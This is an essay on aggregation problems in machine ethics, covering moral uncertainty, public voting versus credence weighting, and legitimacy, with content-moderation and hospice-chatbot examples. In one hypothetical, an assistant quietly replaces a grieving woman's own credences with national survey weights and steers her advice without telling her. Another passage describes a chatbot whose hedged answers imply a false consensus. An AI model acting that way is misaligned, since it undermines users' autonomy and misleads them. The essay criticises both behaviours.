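Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that a developer who finds ethics too hard and leaves it to the public still has to make moral judgements. The developer must decide who takes part, how to measure their views and which rule to use, and each of these is a moral choice. They credit the argument to an earlier paper by Seth Baum, and add that these choices can be harder to inspect than direct moral judgements because they are hidden in a trained model.

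Baum and Slavkovik's example is a content moderation system. A user posts the photograph known as "Napalm Girl", which shows a naked child, Phan Thi Kim Phúc, during the Vietnam War. She is still alive. The system can remove the post or leave it up, and they mark how each option fares on three considerations.

| | Protecting children | Public access | Historical record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the post | + | neutral | − |
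| Leave it up | − | + | + |

The system has to combine these marks somehow. If it counts the plus signs, leaving the post up wins by two to one. If an option needs at least two plus signs to be permissible, leaving the post up is the only permissible choice. If a single minus sign is enough to forbid an option, both options are forbidden. So people who agree on every mark in the table can still reach different conclusions.

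If the company replaces the table with a public vote, it must decide whether Phan Thi Kim Phúc has one vote like everyone else or a veto. It must also decide whether to ask about this photograph or about images of naked children in general, since people who support a general ban might make an exception for this one. It cannot answer these questions well without a view about privacy, childhood or history.

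Baum and Slavkovik want developers who consult people to state their assumptions and leave the results open to challenge and revision. They do not conclude that developers should stop consulting people. Their argument is convincing against anyone who holds a vote to escape their own uncertainty, because that person must still judge how reliable the voters are.

The argument is weaker against someone who takes a vote because people disagree. Baum and Slavkovik treat the two uses of voting alike because they define moral uncertainty as arising when there is "no agreement or clear guidance" about which principles should govern a decision, which covers both one agent's uncertainty and disagreement among people. The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, whom they criticize, start from the claims that different people have on an AI system, and want its principles to come from a fair public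 process. Their case rests on legitimacy, meaning that people who live with a decision should have reason to accept the authority behind it even if they think the decision is wrong. Someone who wants the photograph removed can accept losing a fair vote, but she has much less reason to accept that a company kept it because its engineers had a credence of 0.6 in free expression.

On this view, a vote is meant to relocate the moral judgement, so the fact that it does is no objection. It replaces a question people cannot agree on with one they might agree on. People with opposing views on nudity, war photography and the privacy of children may all accept one vote each as a fair way to decide. The procedure still rests on a moral principle, as Baum and Slavkovik insist, but that principle can be less controversial than the questions being voted on.

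Sometimes the procedure is just as controversial. People who think Phan Thi Kim Phúc should have a veto will not accept a rule that gives her one vote among millions. A fair process can also produce a terrible result. Neuman (2026) points out in *Justice After Identity* that a population might strongly support a discriminatory policy, and that this would not make the policy just. Neuman treats people's preferences as evidence that matters for alignment but not as the final standard. A legitimate procedure therefore works best within limits that protect people from the majority, and the designers have to defend those limits with moral arguments. They will be uncertain about where some of the limits belong, so they still need a way to handle moral uncertainty.

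Neuman explores a different way to avoid choosing between people, which is to rely on what a language model has absorbed from an enormous range of human writing. Such a model has no class, nationality or childhood of its own, so it might offer a "view from everywhere". But the influence of each outlook on the model depends partly on how much its supporters have written and which texts the developer selected. Neither factor measures how likely an outlook is to be correct or how many people hold it. Neuman also warns that training can produce calm, moderate answers that hide a real conflict between groups.

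### One user or a whole public

Baum and Slavkovik think the right method depends partly on whom a system serves. Someone who considers nudity intrinsically wrong may want their phone to block nude images. If the phone followed the average opinion of all users, it would override that person on a matter that is theirs to decide. Sen's paradox concerns private matters of this kind.

The same mistake is possible in less private matters. Suppose a woman whose father is dying asks her personal assistant whether to urge his doctors to tell him everything. She has thought about it and has credence 0.6 in view 1, so with the hospice's scores she should prefer option B. But the developer trained the assistant on a national survey in which 90% of people favoured view 1. Using 0.9 as the weight, the assistant scores A at 9 and B at 7.9 and advises her to press for full disclosure. She may want to know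 that most people disagree with her, and it might change her mind. Instead, the assistant has decided for her, without giving her an argument or telling her that it used other people's views in place of her own.

Szabo and Modgil describe a better approach in another example. Sally is choosing between holidays in Malaga and Lanzarote, and prefers Malaga after her assistant estimates the carbon footprint of each. The assistant reminds her that she has usually chosen places with better-value hotels, which favours Lanzarote. She replies that she will hardly be in the hotel, so sustainability matters more this time, and the assistant remembers this for later. Szabo and Modgil describe the change as a shift in her moral credences, but Sally doesn't seem to doubt any theory. She cares about both cost and the climate and has decided how much each matters on this trip. By asking for her reasons,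 the assistant can find out whether she is unsure which theory is right or is weighing things she values, without considering anyone else's holiday preferences.

The opposite mistake is to run a public system on one person's credences. Suppose a company's chatbot answers patients in a hundred hospices, and an engineer sets its weights by her own 0.75 credence in view 1. The chatbot follows option B, which scores 7.75 against 7.5 for A. Then she reads a persuasive paper and her credence rises to 0.8. A now scores 8 and B scores 7.8, so the next day the chatbot starts volunteering prognoses to patients who only asked about their medication. This would be a reasonable change of mind if she were deciding for herself. But thousands of patients and relatives are now subject to a rule they had no part in making, and they could object to that even if the paper was right.

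A public system can also mislead people by hedging. If the chatbot always recommends option B as the balanced answer, users may think there is a consensus behind it, when 60% of people would have preferred A and 40% C. A developer could avoid this by having the chatbot say that people disagree and give each side's reasons. That wouldn't settle what the chatbot should tell a patient, but it would let people see that somebody had made a choice.

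One way to reduce the conflict is to build several systems. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends who cannot agree on a restaurant and split up so that nobody has to eat somewhere they hate. Hospices in different communities could use different chatbots. But a national government may need one system for everybody, and systems with competing goals could conflict with one another. At the extreme, each user would have a personal system. Halpern and colleagues warn that this could narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. A daughter who is unsure about view 1 needs an assistant that presents the case against her current leaning, because her credences ought to respond to arguments.

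Other people's claims also limit personal control. The daughter can decide what she thinks her father should hear, but if she tells her assistant to write to his doctors asking them to keep the truth from him, he has a claim too, and her credences cannot settle it. The same limit applies to the hospice's chatbot, which could let each patient choose how much to hear. That would make most of its night-time conversations a personal matter, but the trustees would still need a rule for everyone about whether a family may change a patient's setting.
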